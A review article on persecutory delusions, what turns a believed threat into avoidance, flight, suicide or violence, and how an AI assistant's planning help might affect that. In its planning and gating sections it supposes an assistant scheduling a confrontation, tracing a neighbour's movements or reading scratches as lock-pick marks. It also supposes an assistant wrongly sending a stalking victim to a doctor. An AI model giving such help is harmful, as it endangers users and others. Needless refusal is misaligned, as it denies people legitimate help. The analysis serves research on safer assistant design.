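# Persecutory Delusions, Risky Action and Planning Help from AI Assistants

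## Persecutory beliefs, protective action and planning help: the basic terms

A delusion is a belief that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. A persecutory delusion is a firmly held, false belief that others intend to harm the person. The supposed persecutors may be neighbours, relatives, a secret service or an evil spirit. Such delusions are a central symptom of psychosis, the loss of contact with reality that occurs in schizophrenia and several other disorders. In *Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions*, Freeman and Garety (2014) say that over 70% of patients have a persecutory delusion at their first episode of psychosis, and that it is the type of delusion people are most likely to act on.

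People with persecutory beliefs mostly protect themselves by keeping away from whatever seems dangerous. A few flee, confront the supposed persecutor, harm themselves or attack. Any of these takes some planning, and a frightened person can now ask for help from an AI assistant, a chatbot such as ChatGPT that answers questions and carries out tasks. The assistant usually has only the person's own account of the situation.

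### What makes a belief a delusion

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two slightly different descriptions of delusion in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The glossary defines a delusion as a false belief, based on incorrect inference about the outside world, that a person keeps despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. It excludes beliefs that are ordinary in the person's culture. The chapter on psychotic disorders omits the word "false" and describes a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in response to conflicting evidence.

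Philosophers have questioned whether a delusion must be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) gives the example of someone with the delusion that a neighbour is a terrorist, which might happen to be true. On this view, a belief is delusional because it resists counterevidence, whether or not it is true. Another objection is that many delusions cannot be decisively tested. It is hard to think, for example, what would prove to a frightened person that nobody is watching the house.

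Researchers mostly define persecutory delusions using Freeman and Garety's criteria. The person believes without foundation that harm is occurring or will occur, and believes that the persecutor intends it. A groundless fear of catching a disease does not qualify, because the person does not think anyone intends the harm. The harm can be physical, psychological, social or financial (Freeman, Isham and Waite, 2025, *A counterweight model for understanding and treating persecutory delusions*). The thirty patients in *Virtual reality in the treatment of persecutory delusions* included people who believed that someone intended to kill them and others who believed that people did things to belittle them. To enter that study, patients had to hold the delusion with at least 50% conviction, so "firmly held" can mean well short of certainty.

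A persecutory belief is any belief that others intend harm, whether true, false or not yet known to be either. This wider term is needed for cases where nobody has established the facts, which are nearly all the cases an AI assistant encounters.

### Ordinary mistrust and real enemies

Everyone has to judge whom to trust, often with little evidence. In *Understanding and Treating Persecutory Delusions*, Freeman (2024) describes paranoia as a form of this everyday judgement that is too negative. He places persecutory delusions at the severe end of a continuum, on which many people have a few paranoid thoughts and a small number have a lot of them. He acknowledges that some psychiatrists dispute the continuum. Still, mild cases are common, and no obvious line separates them from severe ones in conversation.

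People who report being followed may be facing a real threat. In *The Phenomenology of Group Stalking ('Gang-Stalking')*, Sheridan, James and Roth (2020) give a conservative estimate of how many people ever experience stalking: about 8% of women and 2% of men. They also estimate that 0.66% of women and 0.17% of men experience "gang-stalking", in which a large and coordinated group seems to follow and harass them. Clinicians often diagnose persecutory delusions in people who report gang-stalking. On these figures, real stalking is roughly twelve times as common as reported gang-stalking, so a listener who treats every story of pursuit as a symptom will wrong many people. Freeman, Isham and Waite note that patients are more likely than others to live in difficult settings and meet hostility, and that a person can be both paranoid and under real threat.

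Trained interviewers also rely on judgement here. Appelbaum and colleagues (1999), in *Dimensional Approach to Delusions*, screened 1,136 recently admitted psychiatric inpatients at three American sites. The clinicians asked 17 questions about unusual beliefs, followed them up, read the medical records and then decided whether, for instance, someone in the neighbourhood really was trying to harm the patient. Their instructions were to count doubtful cases as delusions. That rule is sensible for a study of delusions, but it works poorly for a person with a real stalker, whose true belief could be counted as a delusion.

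Psychiatrists can mistake a true belief for a delusion for years. *When Delusion Becomes Reality* (Parsapoor and Sayyah, 2026) describes a 42-year-old woman whom several psychiatrists treated over six years for the supposed delusion that her husband was unfaithful. Three antipsychotic drugs, tried in turn, did not change her belief. Her doctors took this as a sign of a stubborn illness and moved on to electroconvulsive therapy. After the first session, her husband confessed to a long affair and a secret second marriage. Her belief was about infidelity, not persecution, and one case can't show how often this happens. But her doctors had checked her story with her husband, the person with the most reason to lie, and anyone who checks a story of stalking or abuse with the family could be misled in the same way.

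Listeners can also mistake a persecutory delusion for a real threat. In *Schizophrenia: jinn, magic or disease?*, an interview study of Baloch families caring for a patient, one woman recalled that her husband returned from another city and said her brothers had sent someone to kill him. The families took the accusation seriously and proposed negotiations. Relatives who did not live with the patient were more likely to believe such delusions. An AI assistant cannot observe the household at all, which might make its replies more likely to treat a delusion as true, though this is only an inference.

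### How persecutory beliefs differ from one another

Two people who believe that a neighbour wants them dead may be in quite different states, so clinicians rate a delusion on several dimensions. Conviction is how strongly the person holds the belief, preoccupation is how much time they spend thinking about it, and distress is how much it upsets them. Organisation is how far they have joined separate suspicions into one account, with persecutors, methods and a motive.

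People may believe that there is an organised conspiracy against them without naming a particular culprit. Sheridan and her colleagues analysed fifty accounts of gang-stalking that people had published online. Forty described a conspiracy, but only twenty gave a reason for it, and none of those twenty named a particular person as responsible.

The emotion that a belief causes also needs its own rating, because "distress" covers feelings that may lead people to act differently. The rating scale in *Delusion progression process from the perspective of patients with psychoses* has one item for anxiety and tension and another for excitement and anger. Anger due to delusions, meaning anger that the belief provokes, also differs from an angry temperament the person already had.

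Among the 328 patients whom Appelbaum and colleagues rated as definitely or possibly deluded, those who scored high on one of these dimensions tended to score only somewhat higher on the others (correlations ran from 0.15 to 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match). Conviction had no significant relationship with acting on the belief in the two months before admission. Acting was associated with negative emotion, and persecutory delusions rated especially high on both. "Action" in that study covers anything the patient did because of the delusion, and most of it was presumably not violent. All the patients were ill enough to be in hospital.

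Halverson, Kittleson and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller study, *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*, which tested 75 people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders after a hospital stay. Anxiety, depression and repetitive negative thinking were related to preoccupation and distress, but not to conviction. Conviction was related only to how people revised a belief when given new evidence, and that link weakened to borderline significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. A person's certainty is therefore a poor guide for a listener trying to predict what the person will do next.

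### From staying indoors to attacking

A safety behaviour is an action meant to reduce a believed threat. Freeman (2026), in *Helping Patients With Persecutory Delusions Find Safety*, lists typical ones: keeping the curtains closed, checking locks, going out only at certain hours or with a companion, staying vigilant, and planning an escape. These would be reasonable if the threat were real. One problem is that they stop the person from finding out that the feared harm would not have happened without them.

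Most people with persecutory delusions are never violent. The risky actions are more varied than the public image of the dangerous paranoiac suggests, and several are safety behaviours taken further:

- violence against the supposed persecutor or a bystander
- suicide and self-harm
- flight, such as abandoning a home or a job, or leaving the country
- confrontation, from shouted accusations to turning up at someone's door
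- carrying a weapon for protection
- refusing food that the person thinks is poisoned, or medicine that seems part of the plot
- covert surveillance, such as following, filming or recording the people under suspicion

Surveillance, which may seem the mildest of these safety behaviours, can create a conflict that did not exist before. *Social Semiotics of Gangstalking Evidence Videos on YouTube* (Lustig, Brookes and Hunt, 2021) examines fifty videos in which people who believed they were being gang-stalked filmed strangers to gather proof. Strangers objected to being filmed, and the people filming them presented their hostility as evidence of the plot.

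Suicide deserves as much attention as violence. *Self-harm, suicidal ideation, and the positive symptoms of psychosis* (De Cates, Catone and colleagues, 2021) analysed three British household surveys of between 7,400 and 8,600 people each. The surveys asked whether, in the past year, respondents had felt that people were deliberately acting to harm them or their interests. Those who answered yes had 1.7 to 3.1 times the odds of ever having thought about suicide, after adjustment for depression, sexual abuse, drug use and other factors. They also had higher odds of a past suicide attempt in the first two surveys, but not clearly so in the third. The question covers true beliefs as well as delusions, since someone with a real stalker would also answer yes, and the suicidal thoughts may have come years before the suspicion. An 18-month follow-up of part of the first sample provides better evidence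 on timing. It used a broader question about whether respondents felt that people were against them. That feeling predicted that existing suicidal thoughts would persist, but did not predict later attempts. There is less research on delusional disorder, in which delusions occur without most other signs of psychosis. *Suicidal Ideation and Suicidal Behaviour in Delusional Disorder* (González-Rodríguez, Molina-Andreu and colleagues, 2014) searched more than three decades of literature and found ten studies.

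### Planning help is not the same as agreement

Planning help is practical assistance that moves a person closer to taking an action. It can involve steps, timing, locations, purchases, drafts, searches or interpreting evidence. Much of it is harmless or plainly good, such as explaining how to fit a better lock or drafting a complaint to the police.

Suppose a man tells an assistant that his neighbour comes into his flat at night and moves his belongings, and asks when the neighbour is likely to be home alone. One reply might agree that the neighbour is persecuting him but offer no practical help. Another might suggest that there could be an innocent explanation, then explain how to find out the neighbour's working hours. The second reply is more sceptical about the belief but does more to make a confrontation likely. A test that checks only whether a chatbot endorses delusions would still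 score the second reply higher.

The separation also helps the man. An assistant can help him with the lock, and decline to trace the neighbour's movements, without deciding whether the neighbour has been in the flat. Similarly, Freeman advises therapists to explore the evidence for a patient's fear while staying open to the possibility that it is partly or completely correct, and sees no need to dispute the delusion directly. It is unclear whether a chatbot could do this, since a therapist meets the patient repeatedly and can see how things develop.

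The distinction is harder to draw when an assistant interprets evidence. If the man uploads a photograph of scratches on his door and asks what made them, an answer that attributes them to a lock pick endorses his belief and gives him a reason to act on it. Lustig and his co-authors describe narrators who point out something unremarkable, such as a car or a neighbour's light, and explain why it matters. An assistant that does this on request does the most important part of the planning.

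### Gates and their errors

A gate is a rule that determines whether an assistant gives, changes, delays or declines planning help. Under one gate, the assistant might decline to trace any private individual's movements, whoever asks. Another gate might depend on signs in the conversation. For example, the assistant might ask about immediate danger before helping someone leave home in the middle of the night.

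Any gate will sometimes be wrong. A false positive occurs when the gate withholds help from someone who would have done no harm with it. This can happen because a real threat looked like a delusion, as when a stalking victim asks how to find a tracking device on her car and the assistant advises her to see a doctor. It can also happen when the person is deluded but would only have fitted a lock or filed a complaint. Correcting the first kind of mistake requires better knowledge of the facts, but the second would remain even if the assistant could identify every delusion, because most deluded people are not about to hurt anyone.

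A false negative is help that contributes to a harmful act, including an act against oneself. The person need not be deluded. If someone with a real stalker gets the stalker's address from an assistant and uses it to attack him, that help is also a false negative. It can be hard to judge whether the help contributed, since the person might have found the address elsewhere within minutes. Help that entrenches a delusion but leads to no harmful act is neither a false positive nor a false negative, although it may seriously harm the person.

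The number of errors of each kind that a gate makes depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of a group in which the outcome occurs. In the hospital sample of Appelbaum and colleagues, 71% of patients with schizophrenia had delusions but only 12% of those with depression did, so the same ambiguous remark should have raised more suspicion of a delusion when it came from a patient with schizophrenia. Serious harm is much rarer than delusion, so a gate that aims to prevent it must pick out a few people from a large, mostly harmless group.

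Studies of patients can show what people do about a believed threat and which features of the belief precede violence. Reconstructions of past attacks can show how attackers prepared, but not how many people prepared in the same way and stopped. Court filings can show what plaintiffs allege that a chatbot wrote. Chat records and usage figures can show how such conversations run and roughly how common they are, and tests with simulated users can show how a model replies. None of this chatbot evidence can by itself establish that the help changed what a real person did.

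## Theories of how a believed threat leads to action

Someone who believes that a neighbour intends to kill them has a reason to act, but the belief alone does not determine whether they will hide or attack. Researchers have offered three main explanations of what turns the belief into action, which focus on fear, the content of the belief and anger. None of them covers practical help from someone else. The nearest evidence on such help comes from experiments on how planning affects ordinary behaviour.

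### Fear, precautions and the harm that never comes

Freeman, Garety and colleagues (2002), in *A cognitive model of persecutory delusions*, proposed that people form these delusions while trying to make sense of strange or upsetting experiences. *Helping patients with paranoid and suspicious thoughts* (Freeman and Garety, 2006) describes how this happens. Stress, lost sleep or drugs leave a person in an odd state, in which sounds seem intrusive or ordinary events seem significant. The person goes out, notices strangers' expressions, and looks for an explanation for both the expressions and the odd feeling. Being on edge from lack of sleep could explain both, but anxious people already expect danger, so they are more likely to conclude that the strangers are a threat.

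Freeman and Garety say that researchers have paid little attention to where the idea of deliberate harm comes from. They suggest that unexpressed irritation or resentment may contribute, because anger involves blaming somebody. People who trust nobody then brood on the suspicion alone, so nobody offers them another interpretation. If they also tend to reach conclusions on little evidence, they can become almost certain that the suspicion is true. Freeman reports in *Persecutory delusions* (2016) that three quarters of patients with delusions give no alternative explanation for the events they cite as evidence.

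The frightened person takes precautions, known as safety behaviours. Freeman lists these among six processes that keep the belief going; the others are worry, low self-confidence, odd internal states, poor sleep and biased reasoning. When no harm comes, the person credits the precaution and continues to believe in the threat.

A simple calculation shows why this is hard to escape. Suppose a man thinks there is an 80% chance that his neighbour means to attack him. He bolts his door every night and is sure that the bolts would stop any attack. He expects a quiet night whether or not the neighbour is dangerous, so a quiet night gives him no reason to change his mind. Now suppose he leaves the door unbolted and thinks a dangerous neighbour would have a 50% chance of attacking on any given night. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, his estimate should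 fall to about 67% after one quiet night and 50% after two.

Some patients hold beliefs that stop them from learning that they are safe even when they drop their precautions. Freeman wrote in 2026 that patients may take a period of safety as a trick to make them lower their defences, or think that their persecutors are prepared to wait. If the man believes that his neighbour is waiting for him to relax, he will not take quiet nights without the bolts as evidence of safety either.

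This reasoning also applies to real threats. A woman who varies her route home to avoid a stalker can't tell whether he has stopped looking for her or just can't find her. So the fact that someone keeps taking precautions doesn't show that their belief is false. But if the model is right, an AI assistant that helps someone with a delusion plan better precautions may help sustain the delusion, even when the precautions hurt nobody.

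### Being safe enough now

The counterweight account, which Freeman and colleagues published in 2025, extends the model and applies it to treatment. It compares the mind to a pair of scales, in which ten kinds of factor add weight to the threat belief, including past trauma, anxious arousal, threatening voices, worry, withdrawal and a sense that the persecutors are in control. The account includes this many because no single cause has much effect by itself. In an earlier study of 22 possible causes, all 22 were associated with paranoia, and 13 together explained two thirds of its variation.

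Arguing directly against a persecutory delusion seldom weakens it. Freeman and Garety give one reason, using an imaginary Mr Smith who feels anxious outdoors and notices people looking at him. Telling him that he is ill does not explain why they look, whereas the idea that they know about his past and dislike him does. So the therapist instead helps the patient build a second belief, that the patient may be safe enough now, in certain places and at certain times. This belief does not dispute what happened in the past and can exist alongside the delusion. One patient, Rachel, believed that people were setting fire to her home. Over many months she practised trusting people, and her belief that she was safe gradually became the stronger one.

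If the two beliefs coexist, a person's behaviour should depend on which is stronger at the time. A man might walk to the shop in the morning and barricade his door that night, after hours of worry and no sleep. An assistant that sees only his night-time messages would get a poor idea of how he usually acts.

### Violence that makes sense if the belief is true

The cognitive model explains avoidance better than attack. Link and Stueve (1994) studied violence in *Psychotic Symptoms and the Violent/Illegal Behavior of Mental Patients*, using interviews with psychiatric patients and other residents of Washington Heights, a New York neighbourhood. They found that only some psychotic symptoms were related to violence, and called these threat/control-override symptoms. These are beliefs that others mean harm or that outside forces control one's mind. The relationship also appeared among residents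 who had never had psychiatric treatment.

In *Real in Their Consequences*, Link, Monahan and colleagues (1999) explained the pattern with the Thomas theorem, the sociological principle that situations people define as real have real consequences. A person who thinks someone is about to kill them may see attacking that person as self-defence. A person who thinks an outside force is directing their thoughts may no longer be able to rely on their own restraint. In both cases, the violence is understandable if one supposes that the belief is true.

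The principle predicts that a delusion without threat or outside control, such as the belief that one is a great inventor, should not make violence more likely, however severe the illness. This fits the 1999 study, which used psychiatrists' interviews in Israel and found that other equally severe symptoms had no relationship with violence once the researchers took threat/control-override symptoms into account.

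Many responses make sense if a belief is assumed to be true. Someone who believes a neighbour plans to kill them might call the police, move house or sleep at a friend's. The principle explains why an attack makes sense to the attacker, but not why that person attacked when most people with the same belief do not. Link and Stueve described the symptoms as an "internal opportunity structure" that makes violence more or less likely, and warned against using them to predict what an individual will do. Later studies have not consistently replicated the association between these symptoms and violence.

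### Anger at a perceived wrong

Kennedy's *Anger and Irritability* (1992) defines anger as a feeling that people experience as a motivation to warn, intimidate or attack whoever seems to threaten or challenge them. Anger in this sense is already directed at the other person, so it might supply the direction that the threat/control-override principle lacks.

But fear and anger often occur together. Kennedy, Kemp and Dyer (1992), in *Fear and Anger in Delusional (Paranoid) Disorder*, studied 15 patients under forensic supervision after violent or threatening acts. The patients and people who knew them described a persistent mood of fear and defensive anger that had lasted for more than a month before the offence. Some patients had also fled or barricaded themselves in. In three cases, the violence was unrelated to the delusions. Because the study included only people who had been violent or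 threatening, it can't show how many people with the same mood harmed nobody.

Adams and Yanos propose a stronger version of the anger account, which Lambe, Cooper and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Psychological framework to understand interpersonal violence by forensic patients with psychosis*. In this model, anger is the main driver of violence in psychosis, and drink, drugs and impulsivity add to the risk. Anger can arise from past victimisation, stress, a habit of seeing hostility in others, and anxious arousal. Under this model, fear can lead to an attack only if it first turns into anger.

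O'Reilly, O'Connell and colleagues (2019), in *Moral cognition, the missing link between psychotic symptoms and acts of violence*, object that many patients who have delusions and are angry about them are still not violent. They propose that the person must also see the act as morally required. They asked psychiatrists who had testified at the trials of 55 patients in Ireland's only forensic hospital to judge what had motivated each act. The psychiatrists judged that 35 cases involved a response to injustice and 30 a response to betrayal, and many cases involved more than one motive. Psychotic symptoms were generally unrelated to how serious the violence was, but some of the moral motives were related to it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because all the patients had been violent, the psychiatrists already knew what each had done, and the researchers chose not to correct for the number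 of comparisons they made.

Lambe and colleagues interviewed 20 male forensic patients about their own violence, and the men's accounts did not divide neatly into fear and anger. The men described attacking in response to a threat, an insult or an injustice. One said that he always attacked first so that nobody could attack him. Another said that lashing out relieved a tightness in his chest, so violence directly reduced his anxiety. The researchers concluded that a sense of threat led to violence when combined with a belief that violence works. When the other person did not attack, the men thought they had scared that person off. An attack can therefore be a safety behaviour as the cognitive model defines it, because it leaves the person with the same mistaken belief that the behaviour prevented harm. However, many of these men had grown up around fights, gangs and weapons, and may have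 learned to rely on violence long before they became ill.

The three accounts lead to different expectations, some of which are inferences from the theories and not claims that the theorists made.

| Account | Effect of fear | Effect of anger | What tips a person from avoiding to attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive model | More precautions, mainly avoidance | Supports the idea that the harm is deliberate | Left open; an attack could be one more precaution |
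| Threat/control-override | Follows from the belief | Not needed to explain violence | Whether an attack would make sense if the belief were true |
| Anger account | Avoidance, unless the fear turns into anger | Moves the person towards the supposed persecutor | Whether the person feels wronged as well as endangered |

The theories disagree most about a man who is terrified of his neighbour but not angry with him. The anger account predicts that he will hide. Under the threat/control-override principle, his beliefs make him a higher risk for violence. The interviews suggest that it matters whether he thinks hiding still works. Cohort studies can test these predictions, and Ullrich, Keers and colleagues, in *Acting on delusions*, describe momentary anger as a key part of the path from persecutory delusions to serious violence.

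If fear and anger lead to different actions, they might also lead to different requests. A frightened person might ask an assistant how to keep someone out, and an angry person might ask where to find him. Nobody has shown that real conversations divide this way, and a frightened person may also want to know where that person is in order to avoid him.

### The gap between intending and doing

A person who decides to act often doesn't. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in strengthening people's intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. (Psychologists call this measure *d*, and by convention treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.)

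A plan of the form "when X happens, I will do Y", which the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer named an implementation intention, narrows the gap between intending to act and acting. Because the person has chosen the moment and the response in advance, they notice the moment more readily when it comes and can begin without deciding again.

In an experiment by Milne, Orbell and Sheeran (2002), students who planned when and where to exercise were much more likely to do it than students who were only given reasons to. Some students read about the danger of heart disease and how exercise reduces it. This made the threat seem greater and strengthened their intention to exercise, but only 35% exercised in the following week, compared with 38% of students who had not read the material. In another group, who read the same material and also wrote down when and where they would exercise, 91% exercised.

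Few later results are as dramatic. *Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65. If results follow a bell curve, about 74% of people who made such a plan did better than the average person who did not. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) extended the analysis to 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action. The effects were larger when the plan had the "if-then" form, people rehearsed it, and they strongly wanted the goal.

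### How planning help could raise the risk

These findings suggest that an assistant could make a harmful act more likely by helping a person move from intention to action, even if it does not make them more convinced or angrier. Suppose a man writes that he has to do something about his neighbour, but has no time, place or method in mind. If the assistant replies with a schedule, such as waiting by the stairs when the neighbour gets home at six, it has turned his intention into an if-then plan. If he then asks to go over the plan again, that is a form of rehearsal.

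Planning help could also supply skills that the person lacks. *When severe violence becomes a script* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) reviews research on crimes that resemble earlier publicised ones, and draws on the criminologist Ray Surette's conclusion that offenders take instructions from the media more than motives. The evidence is better for suicide than for violence. Mohiyeddini cites a meta-analysis in which suicides rose by about 13% in the one to two months after reports of a celebrity's suicide, with a further rise in suicides by the method reported. In other research, suicides increased after reports that described a method and decreased after reports of people coping with a crisis. These results make information about methods a particular concern when a frightened person may be suicidal, although a chatbot's answer to one person differs from news coverage.

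Skill is probably less important in an angry attack. Surette found copying more common in property crime, where instructions are useful, than in violence that expresses a feeling, where most people lack the motive rather than the skill. A man who intends to shout at his neighbour needs no instructions, but he might need them to find a neighbour who has moved away or to get past a locked entrance.

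Lastly, a request for a plan moves the conversation past whether the belief is true, and an assistant that helps can treat the belief as settled. An assistant that works out when the neighbour will be alone acts as if the neighbour is a threat. According to the cognitive model, suspicions harden when nobody offers the person another explanation. Freeman and Garety advise clinicians to acknowledge a patient's distress without agreeing that the threat is real, and to slow down the decision-making that led to the belief.

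### How far the planning research applies

The planning experiments mostly concern goals that people endorse and that nobody wants to prevent, such as exercising or eating better. Researchers could not ethically test plans for attacking someone, and the effect sizes can't be applied to violence, flight or suicide. Even the claim that planning help makes these actions more likely is an inference. The 2024 analysis found that plans helped most when people strongly wanted the goal. This suggests that planning help would add the most risk for someone who already wants to act but has been held back by practical difficulties, and less for someone who is torn about acting.

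Much violence also involves little planning. O'Reilly and colleagues classified the acts of their 55 patients and found 69% mainly reactive, meaning impulsive and emotional, and 31% mainly planned. Fourteen of the mainly reactive acts had some planned element, so 56% of all the acts involved some planning. Planning help could hardly have affected the other 44%. About half of these patients had killed someone, so the proportions may be quite different for minor assaults or confrontations.

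Planned and reactive acts are harder to tell apart than the figures make it seem. An if-then plan works by letting a person act at once, without thinking again. One man described to Lambe and colleagues a rule of hitting first whenever he expected an attack. This rule has the same form, and someone who follows it will look impulsive. Similarly, someone who has decided in advance to use a knife if the neighbour comes to the door may appear to have acted on the spur of the moment.

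Establishing influence in a particular case is difficult too. At the trial of Andrea Yates, who had drowned her five children while severely mentally ill, prosecutors suggested that she had copied an episode of a television drama. The episode did not exist, and an appeals court overturned her conviction. Mohiyeddini argues that a resemblance between an act and earlier material is weak evidence of influence. A stronger sign is a dated change in the person's plans, after they saw the material, that their earlier state does not explain. Chat logs are dated, so they could show whether a time, place or method appeared first in the user's messages or in the assistant's reply, but not what the user would have done without the reply.

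Planning can also hold people back. Anger may fade in the time it takes, and working through the steps can reveal drawbacks the person had not considered. If-then plans can be plans for restraint, such as "when I hear him on the stairs, I will phone my sister". *Strategic automation of emotion regulation* (Schweiger Gallo and colleagues, 2009) offers some experimental support for this, as people afraid of spiders reported less fear when they had planned to stay calm on seeing one. Strong anger may be harder to plan for. One of the men Lambe and colleagues interviewed said he kept resolving to do better next time, but could practise the skills only when he was already angry.

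Freeman's treatment depends on detailed planning. Patient and therapist choose a place to visit, such as a local café, write down what the patient expects to happen, and afterwards compare the prediction with the result. The patient tries not to take their usual precautions, and *Virtual reality in the treatment of persecutory delusions* found that people learned most when they did without them. An assistant asked to help plan such a visit would have to deal with times, routes and crowds, much as it would for someone planning a confrontation. But the visit is meant to test the person's belief that they are in danger, which a confrontation takes for granted.

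## What patients do about the threat: interviews, daily diaries and treatment trials

All three theories assume that people act on persecutory delusions, but psychiatrists once thought that patients seldom acted on delusions of any kind. Eugen Bleuler, who coined the word schizophrenia, wrote in 1924 that patients who claim to be dogs rarely bark. Later textbooks repeated this view or ignored the question. Wessely, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *Acting on delusions. I*, found little data to support this view, so they interviewed 83 patients with delusions soon after admission to three London hospitals.

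### What patients and relatives report

Each patient named the belief that mattered most to them, then answered questions about what it had made them do, or stopped them from doing, in the past month. Sixty per cent reported at least one such action and 20% reported three or more. Thirty-six per cent had stopped meeting friends, 35% had tried to prevent what they feared, and 25% had tried to protect themselves. Eighteen per cent said they had hit someone because of the belief, and 14% had tried to harm themselves. Some of these patients had other kinds of delusions, such as guilt or grandeur.

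The researchers also interviewed people who knew 59 of the patients, mostly close relatives. Four clinicians then judged whether the behaviour these informants described fitted the patient's delusions. This was difficult because some of it looked ordinary. One patient, for example, wore a green tie because he believed that the IRA was watching him and that the tie would protect him. The clinicians concluded that about half the patients had probably or definitely acted on their main delusion in the month before admission, and that 77% had acted on some delusion. Patients were more likely to have acted on their main delusion if it was persecutory.

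Patients and informants often disagreed about whether the patient had acted on a delusion, and the two sets of reports showed no association. A 22-year-old woman believed that people were trying to harm her with occult powers, and said she had done nothing about it. Her parents said that she had assaulted them and her sister, climbed out of a window to escape, and complained to the police about their use of diabolic powers. A 30-year-old woman who thought that people in her neighbourhood were impostors said she had asked them who they really were and looked for somewhere else to live. Her sister had noticed neither, but had noticed that she bought food only in certain shops.

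Presumably, an AI assistant that has only the user's account could talk at length with someone like the first woman and learn nothing about the assaults. But people may write to an assistant while they are still deciding what to do, and mention plans they would leave out of a later interview.

Most actions patients took in response to their delusions were not violent. Of the 59 patients with informants, 17 had been violent in minor ways before admission, and two had committed what the researchers classed as serious violence. Nine had tried to harm themselves. Patients whom clinicians judged to have acted on a delusion were no more likely than the others to have been violent.

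In *Acting on Delusions. II*, a companion study of 79 patients, Buchanan, Reed and colleagues (1993) examined which features of a delusion went with acting on it. Patients who said they had acted were more likely to know of evidence for the belief and to have looked for it. They were also more likely to feel sad, frightened or anxious because of the delusion, and they tended to become less sure of the belief when someone challenged it.

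One possible explanation is that people who are still testing a belief both look for evidence and remain open to doubt. If so, a user who wavers when an assistant questions the belief may be no less likely to act on it. But this extrapolates far from a small study, and none of these correlates held when the researchers used informants' descriptions of behaviour. Patients who talk freely might simply report more actions, searches for evidence and doubts.

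Anger is not among Buchanan's correlates, but it was associated with acting on delusions in a smaller study from India. Verma (2023), in *Understanding and Managing Cognitive Distortions in Individuals With Schizophrenia*, used the same interview with 56 inpatients, 34 of whom had acted on a delusion. Of these 34, 44% were angry, compared with 5% of those who had not acted, while fear was about equally common in both groups. The study is weak evidence because its discussion contradicts its table about which group was angrier.

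Verma's results also show how easily researchers can miss precautions. Relatives said that 8 of the 22 patients classed as not having acted on their delusions felt unsafe at home and took extra precautions, such as locking the door or putting a chain on it. Whether a patient is classed as having acted on a delusion therefore depends partly on whether researchers count such precautions as action.

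### Seven kinds of precaution

The Safety Behaviours Questionnaire, developed by Freeman's group, is an interview about anything the patient has done in the past month to reduce the threat. It groups the answers into seven categories. Most of the examples below come from *Safety behaviors maintain persecutory ideation in individuals with psychotic disorders* (Schönig, Lincoln and Krkovic, 2026).

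| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Avoidance | Staying indoors, keeping off public transport |
| In-situation precautions | Scanning the surroundings, trying not to attract notice, carrying a weapon |
| Escape | Fleeing a place that feels threatening |
| Compliance | Being friendly to suspected persecutors to win their sympathy |
| Help-seeking | Calling friends or the police |
| Aggression | Confronting suspected persecutors |
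| Delusional actions | Thinking of one destination while travelling to another, to mislead persecutors who can read minds |

Nearly every patient takes some precaution, or "safety behaviour". When Freeman's group first used the questionnaire, all 25 patients had taken precautions in the past month, mostly by avoiding things, and the more anxious patients had taken more of them. *Acting on persecutory delusions* (Freeman, Garety and colleagues, 2007) found that 96 of 100 patients had used safety behaviours. In Hamburg, Schönig and colleagues found that 59 of 64 people had used them, including some with only mild persecutory thoughts. Avoidance was the most frequent behaviour in the Hamburg study, and 84% of participants reported taking precautions while in a situation they feared. Aggression and delusional actions were the least common.

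These categories group behaviours by purpose rather than by how dangerous they are. Carrying a weapon and glancing over one's shoulder are both in-situation precautions, so a person who carries a knife on the bus would score under one of the most common categories and might have no score for aggression. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant which knife is easiest to carry may want it only for protection, but could still use it if a stranger came too close.

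In the 2007 study, patients whose case notes recorded serious violence or suicide attempts used more safety behaviours. The case notes covered the patients' histories, but the questionnaire covered only the last month, so the finding cannot show that these precautions lead to violence or suicide attempts. Severe fear could cause all three. Someone who has attacked a neighbour may also have new reasons to expect trouble. Because 96% of these patients took precautions, knowing that a user takes them is almost no help in judging whether that person is dangerous.

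Suicidal thoughts are very common in this group. Freeman, Bold and colleagues (2019) assessed 110 patients in *Suicidal ideation and behaviour in patients with persecutory delusions*, and 84 had wished to be dead or had suicidal thoughts in the past month. Twenty-nine had considered methods without intending to act, 13 had some intent but no specific plan, and seven had intent and a plan. Five had made a suicide attempt or begun one that they or someone else stopped.

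Patients with more severe suicidal thoughts were angrier and more depressed, slept worse and used more safety behaviours. Alcohol and cannabis use were not linked to the severity of suicidal thoughts. The researchers measured everything at about the same time, so the safety behaviours may have been a sign of the same distress rather than a cause of it. By inference, a user who repeatedly asks for help with hiding or escaping may also need help with suicidal thoughts, even if every request is about the persecutors.

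### A week of prompts in Hamburg

An interview about the past month can't show whether precautions come before or after persecutory thoughts. Schönig and colleagues therefore gave their 64 participants smartphones that prompted them ten times a day for a week. At each prompt, participants rated how suspicious they had just been, for example that people were laughing at them. They also rated their fear, sadness, anger and shame, and 14 things they might have done to protect themselves since the previous prompt.

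The researchers compared each answer with the same person's average, then tested whether a higher score on one measure predicted a higher score on another at the next prompt, about 80 minutes later. The results fit a cycle:

| Higher than usual at one prompt | Higher at the next prompt | β |
|---|---|---|
| Persecutory thoughts | Safety behaviour | .16 |
| Negative emotion | Safety behaviour | .11 |
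| Safety behaviour | Persecutory thoughts | .13 |
| Safety behaviour | Negative emotion | .18 |

A β of .13 means that a rise of one standard deviation in safety behaviour went with a rise of 0.13 standard deviations in persecutory thoughts at the next prompt. If the figures were simple correlations, they would account for about 1% to 3% of the variation. Schönig and colleagues call the effects small and conclude that safety behaviour is one of many factors that sustain persecutory thoughts. About three quarters of the variation in suspicion and precautions came from some participants scoring consistently higher than others.

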